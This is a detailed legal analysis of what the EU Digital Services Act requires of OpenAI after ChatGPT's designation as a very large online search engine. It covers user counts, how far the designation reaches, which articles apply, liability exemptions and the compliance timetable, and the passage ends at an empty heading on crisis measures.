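# What the EU's Digital Services Act requires of OpenAI for ChatGPT from the end of 2026

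## How ChatGPT came under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, is the European Union's law on the duties of online intermediaries, which are companies that carry, store or help people find information from others. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, put ChatGPT in the law's strictest tier by designating it a very large online search engine. The designation gave OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, four months to prepare for the duties that come with it. The only other search services in the tier are Google Search and Microsoft Bing, as PYMNTS reported in *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*. The rest are platforms such as social networks and marketplaces.

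### The tiers of the law

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies only to "intermediary services" offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based. An intermediary may transmit information (as an internet access provider does), keep temporary copies to speed up transmission, or host, which means storing information at a user's request. The law exempts intermediaries from liability under certain conditions. A host, for example, is not liable for illegal material that a user has stored with it if it does not know of the material and removes it quickly after finding out. The law separately imposes duties, which increase as a service becomes more public and then as it becomes larger.

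| Tier | Typical services | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|
| All intermediaries | Internet access providers, caching services, and everything below | Name contact points; explain content restrictions in the terms and conditions; report yearly on content moderation |
| Hosts | Cloud storage, web hosting | Accept notices of illegal content; give reasons for restricting a user's content |
| Online platforms | Social networks, marketplaces | Handle complaints; label advertisements; avoid manipulative design; protect minors |
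| Very large platforms and search engines | Designated services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce risks to society; pay for audits; open data to researchers |

A host becomes a platform when it also spreads its users' content to the public. A social network is a platform because it shows users' posts to everyone, whereas cloud storage only keeps files for its customers. A service does not count as a platform if public display is only a minor side feature, such as the comments under a newspaper's articles.

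Search engines do not fit neatly into these tiers. The European Parliament and Council defined an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites on any subject, and that returns results "in any format". A search engine must meet the duties common to all intermediaries and publish its user numbers, as platforms do. But the articles on manipulative design, advertising labels and the protection of minors apply to "providers of online platforms". A search engine that grows past the threshold can therefore enter the top tier without having been in the platform tier. Lawyers and politicians still disagree about how much of ChatGPT counts as a search engine.

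The DSA dates from 19 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could not yet search the web. Web access changed how the law applied to it. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) recall arguing for the search engine category as early as 2023, when OpenAI was about to launch a version that could go online. By their account, the Commission, and OpenAI in its transparency reports, have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines since 2024. The August 2026 decision therefore moved ChatGPT into the strictest tier and confirmed the search engine category, which OpenAI had already accepted for ChatGPT's search function.

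### Who supervises OpenAI

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. The most important coordinator for a company is the one in the country where it has its main EU establishment. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* identifies OpenAI Ireland Limited as the entity in the Commission's register, so OpenAI's coordinator is the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

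The European Commission takes on supervision of services in the very large tier, in cooperation with the coordinator. It also gains powers to examine the functionalities behind the service and, where applicable, "any related system", according to its announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Brandstätter and Tar (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook*, call ChatGPT the first standalone AI service under direct Commission supervision. The Commission was already investigating the chatbot Grok, but it did so through the social network X, which Grok is built into.

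### How designation works

The procedure in Articles 24 and 33 starts with the company's own count. At least every six months, a platform or search engine must publish its average number of monthly users in the EU over the previous six months. The Commission and the coordinator can ask for a more recent figure and an explanation of how the company calculated it. A coordinator that has reason to think a service has reached 45 million users must tell the Commission, which then adopts a decision after consulting the country of establishment or considering the coordinator's information.

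The threshold of 45 million users is roughly a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more. Even if a company publishes no user figures, the Commission may use any other information it has to determine whether the company reaches the threshold, but it must then give the company 10 working days to comment.

Designation under Article 33 depends on a service's category and size, not on whether it causes harm. Designation is not a finding of wrongdoing, as Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026) points out. Article 33 also sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, which mattered in OpenAI's case.

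After deciding to designate a service, the Commission notifies the provider, the coordinator and the European Board for Digital Services, which is made up of the national coordinators. The extra duties apply to the provider from four months after that notification, which the law calls the date of application. If the service then stays below the threshold for an uninterrupted year, the Commission must end the designation.

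### The user numbers and what they count

OpenAI publishes its EU user figure for "ChatGPT search", its name for ChatGPT's online search features. The two earliest figures come from Goodwin's *ChatGPT search has 41 million average monthly users in EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

| Period ending | Average monthly active recipients in the EU | Multiple of the threshold |
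|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

ChatGPT search's EU user numbers nearly tripled in the half year when it crossed the threshold, but grew by about 17% in the most recent half year. It would now have to lose three quarters of its EU users before OpenAI might be able to leave the tier.

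An "active recipient" of a search engine is a person who submits a query and sees indexed information in response. European Commission staff explained how to count these people in *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023). Visitors count whether or not they log in. Someone who uses both the website and the phone app should count once, but the law does not authorise companies to track people to find duplicates, so some double counting is likely to remain. Companies that can recognise bots may leave them out. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

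The size of Google Search's lead over ChatGPT search depends heavily on how users are counted. Goodwin adds Google Search's 355.7 million signed-in and 424.4 million signed-out monthly users and concludes that Google was nearly 20 times bigger than ChatGPT search in early 2025. But the total of about 780 million is well above the EU's population, so many people must be counted twice. The signed-out figure alone would make Google about ten times bigger.

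OpenAI's number counts people, not queries, so someone who searches once a month counts the same as someone who searches all day. It also excludes anyone who used ChatGPT only to chat, draft or write code without searching the web. OpenAI said in October 2025 that the figure covered search and "not ChatGPT use as a whole" (Euronews, 2025). News reports often omit this qualifier and present the number as ChatGPT's total audience in Europe. Vermeulen and Lemoine call the search users "only a slice" of that audience.

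ChatGPT can consult the web while answering an ordinary question, and OpenAI does not explain on its page whether the count includes people who never asked for a search. The count is so far above 45 million that the answer would probably not have changed the designation, but the uncertainty limits what the figure shows about how Europeans use the product. OpenAI also warns on the page that it made the calculation solely to comply with the DSA.

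### From the threshold to the decision

OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million on 21 October 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *OpenAI inches toward seeing ChatGPT regulated under EU digital rulebook*, wrote the same day that formal designation could still take a few weeks, but it took ten months.

During that time, it was unclear whether a service that composes an answer is a search engine in the same sense as one that returns a list of links. The size of the service was never in doubt. A Commission spokesperson confirmed on 22 October that an assessment had begun and said that the Commission had to decide such matters case by case. *Searching for Answers* (2026), an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, argued in February that such a service is a search engine on a functional reading of the definition. The phrase "in any format" supports that argument because it does not limit search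 engines to services that return links. The requirement that users be able to search "in principle, all websites" is harder to apply to a product that often answers without searching any.

By then the Commission was leaning the same way. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told members of the European Parliament in a written answer of 2 February 2026 that the Commission aimed to conclude the procedure in the first quarter of the year. Stieffatre reported that answer in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* and cited an unnamed Commission source who likened ChatGPT to a search engine because it can send a user to a website on request. The source said the conclusion would have been different if OpenAI had built ChatGPT into a social network, as with Grok.

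The Commission had not made a decision by the end of the first quarter. On 10 April its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was still assessing OpenAI's numbers, according to *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (Williams and Meijer, 2026). On 27 April OpenAI reported about 159 million users. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) covered the new figure the next morning, when the assessment was still running. In July the Commission signalled that it might act as soon as August.

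The reasons for the delay have to be inferred. The Next Web's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) treats it as a sign of how hard the classification was, which fits the Commission's insistence on a case-by-case analysis. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) notes that the Commission was also under pressure from Washington over its regulation of US technology companies. That pressure may also have slowed the decision.

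The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August, along with the discussion forum Reddit and the gaming service Roblox, which were designated as very large online platforms. That brought the number of designated services to 28. In its two-sentence public explanation, the Commission described ChatGPT as an AI system that can respond to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concluded that it is a "hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The announcement does not go through the legal definition part by part, and the Commission had still not published the full decision in early September.

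ChatGPT search had enough users for the strictest tier by the autumn of 2025, but it stayed outside the tier until the Commission had settled on a label for it. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) therefore goes a little far in concluding that reach and risk now drive scrutiny under the DSA more than a service's business model or label.

OpenAI did not publicly contest the decision. Its spokesperson told PYMNTS that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA" and that the company was preparing to meet the additional requirements. This wording is narrower than the Commission's, which designated ChatGPT rather than ChatGPT search. A court challenge would have been awkward because the designation was based on OpenAI's own user numbers.

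### What the tier adds

Articles 34 to 43 contain most of the new duties, which do not all fall due on the same day. OpenAI must:

- assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, meaning broad harms such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, fundamental rights, minors or public health, and take proportionate measures against them;
- follow Commission decisions in a crisis that seriously threatens public security or public health;
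- pay for an independent audit at least once a year;
- keep a public, searchable repository of the advertisements it shows;
- offer an option without profiling (the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person), if ChatGPT uses a recommender system, which selects or orders the information a user sees;
- give data to regulators and to vetted researchers, whom a Digital Services Coordinator has approved;
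- set up a compliance function that is independent of its operations;
- report on content moderation every six months instead of every year, and publish the results of its risk assessments and audits;
- pay an annual fee towards the cost of the Commission's supervision.

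## Which parts of ChatGPT and which duties the designation covers

The Commission's decision names ChatGPT as a whole, but the DSA's duties depend on the type of service, and ChatGPT does several things. There is disagreement over how much of it counts as a search engine. The law is much clearer about which articles apply to search engines, although some press accounts of the designation list duties that apply only to platforms.

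### The definition of a search engine, tested on ChatGPT

Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes in full Article 3(j)'s definition of an online search engine, which has five elements. ChatGPT meets nearly all of them when it searches the web, but does not clearly meet the central one when it answers from its training alone.

| Element of Article 3(j) | ChatGPT with web search | ChatGPT without web search |
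|---|---|---|
| An intermediary service | Disputed | Disputed, and harder to argue |
| Users can input queries | Yes | Yes |
| The queries search, in principle, all websites, or all websites in one language | Yes | No search of websites takes place |
| Queries can be on any subject, as a keyword, voice request, phrase or other input | Yes | Yes |
| The service returns results, in any format, containing information related to the request | Yes | Arguable |

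For a web search, ChatGPT uses outside search providers and material from OpenAI's partners, then writes a summary with links to live pages. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) conclude in *Between search and platform* that this clearly meets the definition. Some websites block OpenAI's crawler, but the words "in principle" in the definition allow for gaps. They point out that Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, and nobody doubts that it is a search engine.

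The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, supports them. Its Recital 119, which deals with chatbots under the DSA, describes a chatbot that searches in principle all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and produces a single output from several sources. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which help courts interpret it but are not binding.) That closely fits ChatGPT search. But the recital treats AI systems as search engines only "to the extent that" they do this, so it is weak support for covering a chatbot that has not searched anything.

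Lorente and Gardhouse nevertheless argue that ChatGPT without web access could qualify too, because its model learned from much of the internet and it meets the same need for information. They cite Hernandez and colleagues (2024), who found that language models retrieve many facts through simple, interpretable operations on their internal representations. Lorente and Gardhouse compare this to looking something up in an index.

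The comparison shows that a model can store facts, but the definition requires a search of websites. A model is trained before the user asks anything, and its answer generally cannot be traced to a particular page. The rule for counting a search engine's users also refers to "indexed" information. If answering from training were enough, an offline chatbot could be a search engine.

A search engine must also be an "intermediary service", and how search engines fit this requirement was unclear even before chatbots. Article 3(j) defines them as intermediary services, but they are not among the DSA's three types of intermediary (transmission or "mere conduit", caching and hosting). The Czech Telecommunication Office's *Glossary of terms* adds them as a fourth type. Lorente and Gardhouse treat them as hosts because they store users' queries to personalise results, and Verfassungsblog makes a similar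 argument about the feedback that chatbots store. The Council of the EU wanted the law to list search engines separately, but the final version does not.

In *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025), Joan Barata, a law professor at Católica University in Porto, doubted that ChatGPT fits any of the three types. The lack of a matching type cannot settle the question on its own, since it would also count against Google Search. Barata's doubt is stronger where ChatGPT writes something new, because an intermediary normally passes on other people's information. Il Sole 24 Ore raises the same difficulty. A summary of web pages still passes on some of what other people wrote, but it is much harder to say that of a poem or a piece of advice.

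### What "hybrid service" means

The DSA does not define the Commission's term "hybrid service". The law firm Burges Salmon thinks ChatGPT is in scope because of its web search, and expects providers of other AI assistants with live search to study the decision closely.

The label does not show whether the Commission thinks the DSA covers all of ChatGPT or only part of it. Under Recital 15, when a company offers a mixture of services, the DSA's provisions should apply only to the services that fall within their scope. OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT search" operates as a search service fits that approach.

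The Commission has already designated products that are only partly online platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messaging. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission designated WhatsApp based on the 51.7 million users of Channels, a broadcasting feature. Private messages and public channels are easy to tell apart, and Recital 14 expressly excludes private messaging from the platform definition. ChatGPT, however, has one text box for everything, and no recital separates its functions in a similar way.

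The retailer Zalando is a less favourable precedent for OpenAI. It sells its own stock alongside other merchants' goods, and the European Commission's list of designated services shows 74.5 million monthly users for retail but only 26.8 million for third-party content. Zalando was designated even though the second figure is well below the threshold of 45 million, so the Commission evidently does not consider itself bound by a company's own division of its service.

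### How far the designation reaches into chat

Politico's reporters read the designation as covering only the parts of ChatGPT that retrieve information, which leaves out most conversation. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* repeats their example about a local election. If a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, the answer should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, even though misinformation could come up in it.

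The two requests can easily be part of one conversation. A user might ask for the candidates, read an answer based on a web search, and then ask which candidate has the best housing policy. The second answer could use pages ChatGPT has already retrieved, a new search, or only what the model learned in training. ChatGPT can search without being asked, so the user may not know which of these happened. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. If the law covered only those answers, about half of ChatGPT's use would fall outside it, and OpenAI could reduce its obligations by making ChatGPT search less often.

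Barata instead wanted to separate AI tools that only assist a search from those that deliver elaborated answers, even when those answers start from a search. This distinction would exclude much of what ChatGPT search does. It is hard to reconcile with the words "in any format", and the Commission has now in effect rejected it by designating a service whose search results are written answers.

Vermeulen and Lemoine argue for a wider reading based on Article 34, which requires the provider of a very large service to assess risks from the design or functioning of the service "and its related systems", including algorithmic systems. The law does not define a related system, but they think there is a case that ChatGPT's chat function is one. If so, OpenAI would have to assess risks from chat even though the Commission had designated ChatGPT only as a search engine.

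OpenAI could answer that a related system is one that supports the designated service, as an ad-selection system supports a social network. In ChatGPT, search arguably supports the chatbot, which uses it as a tool. But the word "related" does not require one system to be subordinate to the other, and chat and search share an interface and a conversation history.

Vermeulen and Lemoine also make a more persuasive fallback argument. Even if chat is not a related system, the design of the underlying model, from its training data to the way it ranks and cites sources, affects the information that search users receive. A model that tends to invent facts or flatter its users can do so in answers based on web pages too. The Commission could therefore examine much of the model while investigating only search.

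This argument does not cover harms that develop in long conversations without any search. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, told Politico that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine". She named emotional dependency and manipulative or addictive design as risks that the strongest obligations may not cover, and asked the Commission to clarify how existing rules apply to them. The AI Act may not cover these risks either. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said the act's guidance is "more focused on so-called existential risks than risks to fundamental rights". He still sees the designation as an opportunity to examine ChatGPT's design decisions and treat it as a product.

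The Commission's statements tend to support the wider reading. In October 2025 it told Jahangir that a large language model could be in scope "if it is integrated into a service that is designated", which is how it came to investigate Grok through X. When it designated ChatGPT, it pointed to its power to examine any related system. PYMNTS's *EU Wrestles With How To Apply the Digital Services Act to ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Joris van Hoboken, a law professor in Brussels, had said the Commission could designate either the search function alone, as a search engine, or the model's full capabilities, as a platform or service. The Commission chose something in between, designating ChatGPT as a search engine but naming the product without any stated limit.

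The text of the decision might show which parts of ChatGPT the Commission considers covered. It was still unpublished in early September, when experts told Politico that without it they could not say precisely what OpenAI must do. Publication can take more than two years. In July 2026 the Commission listed six designation decisions as "not yet available", including those for Pornhub from December 2023 and Temu from May 2024. OpenAI, as the addressee, does not have to wait for publication, but researchers and users do. The Commission's first formal request for information may reveal its view sooner.

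### Whether part of ChatGPT is also a platform

Lorente and Gardhouse argue for wider coverage on different grounds. They say that ChatGPT is both a search engine and an online platform, and that OpenAI should assess the risks of both. A platform must first be a host, and they think ChatGPT qualifies as one both because it keeps users' prompts so that people can return to a conversation and because it stores custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files.

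Private prompts fail the further test for a platform, because ChatGPT does not spread them to the public. A user can share a conversation through a link that anyone can open, but Lorente and Gardhouse do not think this is enough, because ChatGPT has no public directory of shared conversations. The case for custom GPTs is much stronger, because their creators can publish them for any registered user to find and use. Under Recital 14, information counts as public if it is easily accessible to users in general, whether or not anyone looks at it.

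Custom GPTs might fall under the exception for minor features. The exception applies only if a feature is minor, cannot work without the main service for objective technical reasons, and is not there to get around the law. Custom GPTs plainly depend on ChatGPT, but whether they are minor is harder to judge because OpenAI has not published how many people use them. The number of users also matters for designation, because the Commission could designate custom GPTs as a very large platform only if they reached the 45 million threshold themselves.

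The ordinary platform duties have no such threshold and exempt only small companies. If the public catalogue of custom GPTs is a platform, those duties already apply to it, regardless of the Commission's August decision about search.

### Which articles bind a search engine

The DSA groups its duties into sections, and each article usually opens by naming the providers it binds. The table applies that wording to ChatGPT as a very large online search engine.

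| Articles | Subject | Providers named in the wording | Does it apply to ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–15 | Contact points, legal representative, terms and conditions, yearly moderation reports | All intermediaries | Yes, and did before designation; a legal representative is only for companies with no EU establishment |
| 16–18 | Notices of illegal content, reasons for restrictions, reports of suspected serious crimes | Hosts | Only to material that it stores for users |
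| 20–23 | Complaints, dispute settlement, trusted flaggers, misuse | Online platforms | No, unless part of it is a platform |
| 24(2)–(3) | Publication of user numbers | Platforms and search engines | Yes, and did before designation |
| 25 | Ban on manipulative interfaces | Online platforms | No, unless part of it is a platform |
| 26 | Advertising labels; ban on targeting by sensitive data | Online platforms | No, unless part of it is a platform |
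| 27 | Disclosure of the main ranking parameters | Online platforms | No, unless part of it is a platform |
| 28 | Protection of minors; ban on profiling them for advertising | Online platforms | No, unless part of it is a platform |
| 29–32 | Checks on traders | Marketplaces | No, unless it lets consumers conclude contracts with traders as a platform |
| 33–37 | Designation, risk assessment, mitigation, crisis measures, audits | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes |
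| 38 | An option without profiling | Very large platforms and search engines that use recommender systems | Yes, if it uses such a system |
| 39 | Advertisement repository | Very large platforms and search engines that show advertisements | Yes, where it shows advertisements |
| 40–43 | Data access, compliance function, public reports, supervisory fee | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes |

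Several press accounts confuse the duties of platforms with those of search engines. PPC Land discusses ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox together and names Articles 26, 28 and 39 as the ones that matter to advertisers. All three apply to Reddit and Roblox, which are platforms, but only Article 39 applies to ChatGPT as a search engine. PPC Land also writes that a designated search engine must disclose its ranking parameters, but that duty is in Article 27, which covers only platforms. The confusion is understandable, because Article 38 describes its requirement as an addition to those in Article 27, which could be read to mean that very large search engines must comply with both. The more natural reading is that Article 38 adds to Article 27 for the platforms already subject to it, and applies on its own to search engines.

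Article 25 of the DSA, which bans manipulative design, binds only providers of online platforms. The European Parliament's summary of the DSA may have contributed to a similar misunderstanding about this ban. It describes the ban as covering "online platforms and interfaces covered by the digital services act", which could be read to include a search engine.

The Irish Times gives the removal of illegal content as an example of the tougher rules that ChatGPT must now follow. Articles 33 to 43 require OpenAI to assess and reduce the risk that its service as a whole spreads illegal content, but they contain no simple order to remove it. Under separate rules, a host must process notices about individual items, and national authorities can issue orders against those items. Recital 30 rules out any general obligation to monitor a service for illegal material.

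The articles for hosts already applied before August to whatever ChatGPT stores for its users, and they still do. Article 16 lets anyone report a specific item that they consider illegal, which works for a published custom GPT or a shared conversation but helps little with a private exchange that nobody else can see. Article 17 requires a host to give reasons when it restricts a user's content or account because the content is illegal or breaks the host's terms.

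Article 18 could matter more for a chatbot than for most hosts, because people may tell a chatbot things they would never post in public. The article requires a host to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If stored prompts count as hosted information, as Lorente and Gardhouse argue, this duty applies once OpenAI becomes aware of a private conversation in which a user describes a plan to hurt someone.

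### What difference the missing platform rules make

OpenAI must still address the subjects of the platform-only articles for ChatGPT, but as risks to assess and mitigate. The European Commission's notice of the designation lists negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being among these risks. Article 28, one of the platform-only articles, directly requires platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Under Articles 34 and 35, OpenAI instead identifies the risks to minors and then chooses its own measures, and the Commission has to show that the assessment or the measures fall short.

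The same applies to manipulative design. The Commission has pursued Meta under the DSA over addictive design aimed at children. Meta's social networks are platforms, so the Commission can use both the platform rules and the risk articles against them. It would have to rely on the risk articles alone against ChatGPT, unless it showed that the feature in question was part of a platform. A case based only on the risk articles would depend on how much of chat the designation covers, which is unresolved.

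Other EU laws apply to ChatGPT regardless of its designation under the DSA. Recital 10 leaves consumer protection and data protection law intact. For example, a misleading sales message in ChatGPT could break the directive on unfair commercial practices, and unlawful use of a child's personal data could break the General Data Protection Regulation. National authorities generally enforce these laws, and the Commission cannot use its DSA powers to do so.

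### Whether a platform label would have protected OpenAI from liability

The Next Web suggests a reason for the Commission to prefer the search engine label. On this argument, if the Commission had called ChatGPT a platform, it would have implied that the model's answers are third-party material that OpenAI merely hosts. OpenAI could then have claimed the "safe harbour" exemption from liability, which platforms receive as hosts, for text that its own product generated.

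Under the DSA, the hosting exemption depends on who provided the information, regardless of the service's designation. Recital 18 says the exemption does not cover information from the provider itself, or cases where the provider plays an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over the information. Suppose ChatGPT falsely tells someone that a named politician has a criminal conviction. No user supplied that claim, so the exemption would not cover it even if ChatGPT were designated as a very large platform. If a user published a custom GPT containing a defamatory document, OpenAI could try to rely on the exemption for the document, even though ChatGPT is designated as a search engine.

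Supporters of a platform label accept this distinction. Lorente and Gardhouse base their case on prompts and custom GPTs, and concede that model outputs do not meet the definition of hosted content. They cite Hacker and colleagues (2023), who wrote that it is the model, "not the user, who produces the text". Hacker and colleagues relied on an EU Court of Justice ruling that a host can lose its exemption if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting users' content. A company that generates content is much more involved in it than one that promotes it.

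The search engine label does not rule out an exemption either. Under Recital 28, search engines can benefit from one to the extent that they qualify as mere conduit, caching or hosting. ChatGPT's answers are unlikely to qualify as mere conduit or caching. For those two categories, Recital 21 requires that the provider not modify the information, apart from technical changes that leave its integrity intact, and a summary that combines several web pages changes it a great deal.

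Some cases are less clear, such as when a user pastes in a defamatory article and asks for a translation. The substance then comes from the user and the wording from the model, so OpenAI could argue that it only processed the user's information automatically. Classifying ChatGPT as a platform might have helped OpenAI make that argument, but a court would still have had to decide whether OpenAI's role was neutral.

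João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, describes ChatGPT as a mixture of search engine, platform and something closer to a publisher of its own content. The liability exemptions do not protect OpenAI when ChatGPT acts as a publisher, but losing an exemption does not make a company liable. Under Recital 17, other EU law or national law determines whether OpenAI is liable for a false or harmful statement that ChatGPT wrote.

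## What falls due at the deadline and what comes later

OpenAI's extra duties under the DSA begin on 31 December 2026 if the Commission notified the company on the day of the designation, or slightly later if the notice came later. By then OpenAI must have finished its first assessment of ChatGPT's risks and have most of the other arrangements working. The first audit can take another year, and the risk assessment may not be public until spring 2028.

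### Why reports give three different deadlines

Published accounts differ on the deadline, giving the end of November, the end of December or January 2027. Under Article 33(6) of the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2022), the duties apply "from four months after the notification to the provider". Four months from 31 August is 31 December, which matches the end-of-December deadline given by PPC Land (2026) and The Irish Times.

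Hajdari (2026) wrote in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the services had four months, until the end of November. That date must be wrong, because it is only three months after the designation. The Next Web made the same mistake. The error may have started with the Commission, since MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), which summarised the Commission's official statement on the morning of 31 August, also gives the end of November. The statement now on the European Commission's website says "by January 2027", so the Commission probably corrected the date after the first reporters had copied it.

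"By January 2027" is consistent with the law if it means that OpenAI must be ready when January begins. The EU's general rules on time limits, from 1971, exclude the day of the notification, and the four months end at the end of 31 December. OpenAI could therefore argue that the duties bind it only from 1 January. Pinsent Masons and Slaughter and May both give January as the deadline, and Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the obligations start applying that month.

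The exact day depends on when OpenAI received the notification. The European Commission's register of designated services, updated on 6 November, gives only the date of the decision. Article 33 requires the Commission to notify a provider "without undue delay", so the notification is unlikely to have arrived more than a few days after the decision. If it arrived on 3 September, for example, the duties would apply from 3 January.

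The Commission can question a company during the four-month preparation period. It sent requests for information to the online shops Temu and Shein on 28 June 2024, four weeks after designating Temu and nine weeks after designating Shein. Both companies were still in that period, but they already had the general duties of online platforms. ChatGPT also had the general duties of a search engine already. The register showed no request to OpenAI by 6 November.

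### The calendar

The dates below assume that OpenAI received the notification on 31 August. They are the latest dates the articles allow, and an early audit would bring the later ones forward.

| Date | What OpenAI must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Finish the first risk assessment | 34 |
| From 31 December 2026 | Have measures against the identified risks in place | 35 |
| From 31 December 2026 | Run the advertisement repository, and offer an option without profiling if ChatGPT uses a recommender system | 38, 39 |
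| From 31 December 2026 | Answer data requests from regulators and vetted researchers | 40 |
| From 31 December 2026 | Have an independent compliance function | 41 |
| From 31 December 2026, if a crisis occurs | Carry out Commission decisions on crisis measures | 36 |
| Before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks | Assess the risks again | 34 |
| By 28 February 2027, then at least every six months | Publish a report on content moderation | 42 |
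| By 31 December 2027, then every year | Repeat the risk assessment | 34 |
| By about 31 December 2027, then every year | Undergo an independent audit | 37 |
| Within a month of receiving an auditor's recommendations | Adopt a report on how it will carry them out, if the audit opinion is not fully positive | 37 |
| Within three months of receiving the audit report, so by about 31 March 2028 | Publish the audit report, the results of the risk assessment and the measures taken | 42 |
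| Every year | Pay the supervisory fee, if any is due | 43 |

Because 28 February 2027 is a Sunday, OpenAI would probably have until Monday 1 March for its first content moderation report under the general rules on time limits. The audit date is less certain. Article 37 requires an audit "at least once a year" but sets no deadline for finishing the first one. The natural reading is a year from the date of application. The first companies in the tier roughly followed that timetable. Their duties began in late August 2023, and most published their first risk and audit reports about 15 months later, in late November 2024.

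The duties that start on 31 December depend on one another, so OpenAI has less than four months for some of the work. The law sets no separate date for risk mitigation, and Article 35 requires measures "tailored to the specific systemic risks" that the assessment identifies. If OpenAI finished the assessment on the last day, it would have no time to design those measures. The compliance officers must also make sure that OpenAI identifies all the relevant risks, which they can hardly do if they start after the assessment is finished.

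Researchers' access to data will probably take longer. OpenAI must be ready to answer requests from the first day, but it does not have to give outside researchers non-public data until the Irish coordinator has approved the researchers and sent OpenAI a request. OpenAI then has 15 days to ask for changes on limited grounds, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide.

OpenAI's release schedule will determine when it has to repeat the risk assessment during the year. If OpenAI launches a major feature on 20 December, the first assessment must cover it, but OpenAI does not yet have to assess it before launch. If OpenAI launches the same feature in mid-January, it must assess the feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Slaughter and May expect this to matter more for AI companies than for older online services because AI models and features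 change often.

### What the public will be able to see

OpenAI must complete a risk assessment by the deadline and send a report of the results to the Commission and the Irish coordinator "without undue delay", but the public may not see the assessment then. Article 42 lets OpenAI delay publication until three months after it receives the audit report. Unless OpenAI publishes early, the due date will be a practical test of the designation, as The Next Web described it, only for regulators. The Next Web also gave the wrong month for that date.

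If no assessment appears in January, that will not indicate whether OpenAI has complied with the law. The Commission can check by asking for the supporting documents, which OpenAI must keep for at least three years.

The long gap is a bigger problem for a fast-changing product, because the first assessment will describe ChatGPT as it was at the end of 2026, and by March 2028 OpenAI should have finished its second yearly assessment. OpenAI may also remove confidential information from the public version, but it must give regulators the complete one.

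The advertisement repository should be the first visible sign of compliance, since Article 39 requires it to be public and searchable from the date of application. The first content moderation report, with user numbers for each EU country, should follow about two months later. The European Board for Digital Services must also report every year on the main risks that very large services have identified. It published its first such report on 18 November 2025, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. A report in late 2027 could draw on OpenAI's first risk assessment, so outsiders may learn something about the assessment before OpenAI has to publish it.

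### The compliance function and the role of management

Article 41 requires OpenAI to have an independent compliance function. This can be a single officer, but it must have enough authority and resources to monitor whether OpenAI follows the DSA. Its head must be an independent senior manager who has distinct responsibility for compliance and reports directly to the company's "management body", usually the board of directors.

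The officers are the regulators' point of contact at OpenAI. They organise the independent audit, advise managers and staff on the law, and check that the company reports its risks properly and takes reasonable measures against them. The head can warn the management body about a risk or a breach without going through the managers who run the product.

The head's protection against dismissal is limited. Under Article 41, the company may not remove the head without the management body's prior approval, so a product executive cannot dismiss an inconvenient compliance officer alone, but the management body still can. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects data protection officers more strongly by forbidding companies to dismiss them for performing their tasks.

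The management body must itself approve the company's strategies for managing the risks and review them at least once a year. It must also spend enough time on risk management, provide adequate resources and take an active part in the decisions, so it cannot leave the subject to the compliance officers or only sign a finished risk assessment.

Article 41 does not specify which company's board has this duty when a provider belongs to an international group. OpenAI's main EU establishment is its Irish company, but the US parent develops the models. If only the Irish company's directors have the duty, they will be accountable for managing risks that arise largely from decisions made in San Francisco. They could meet the requirement to be "actively involved" only if the parent gave them real influence over those decisions. The Commission could test this by asking who approved a particular change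 to ChatGPT and whether the compliance officers had seen it beforehand.

### Crisis measures

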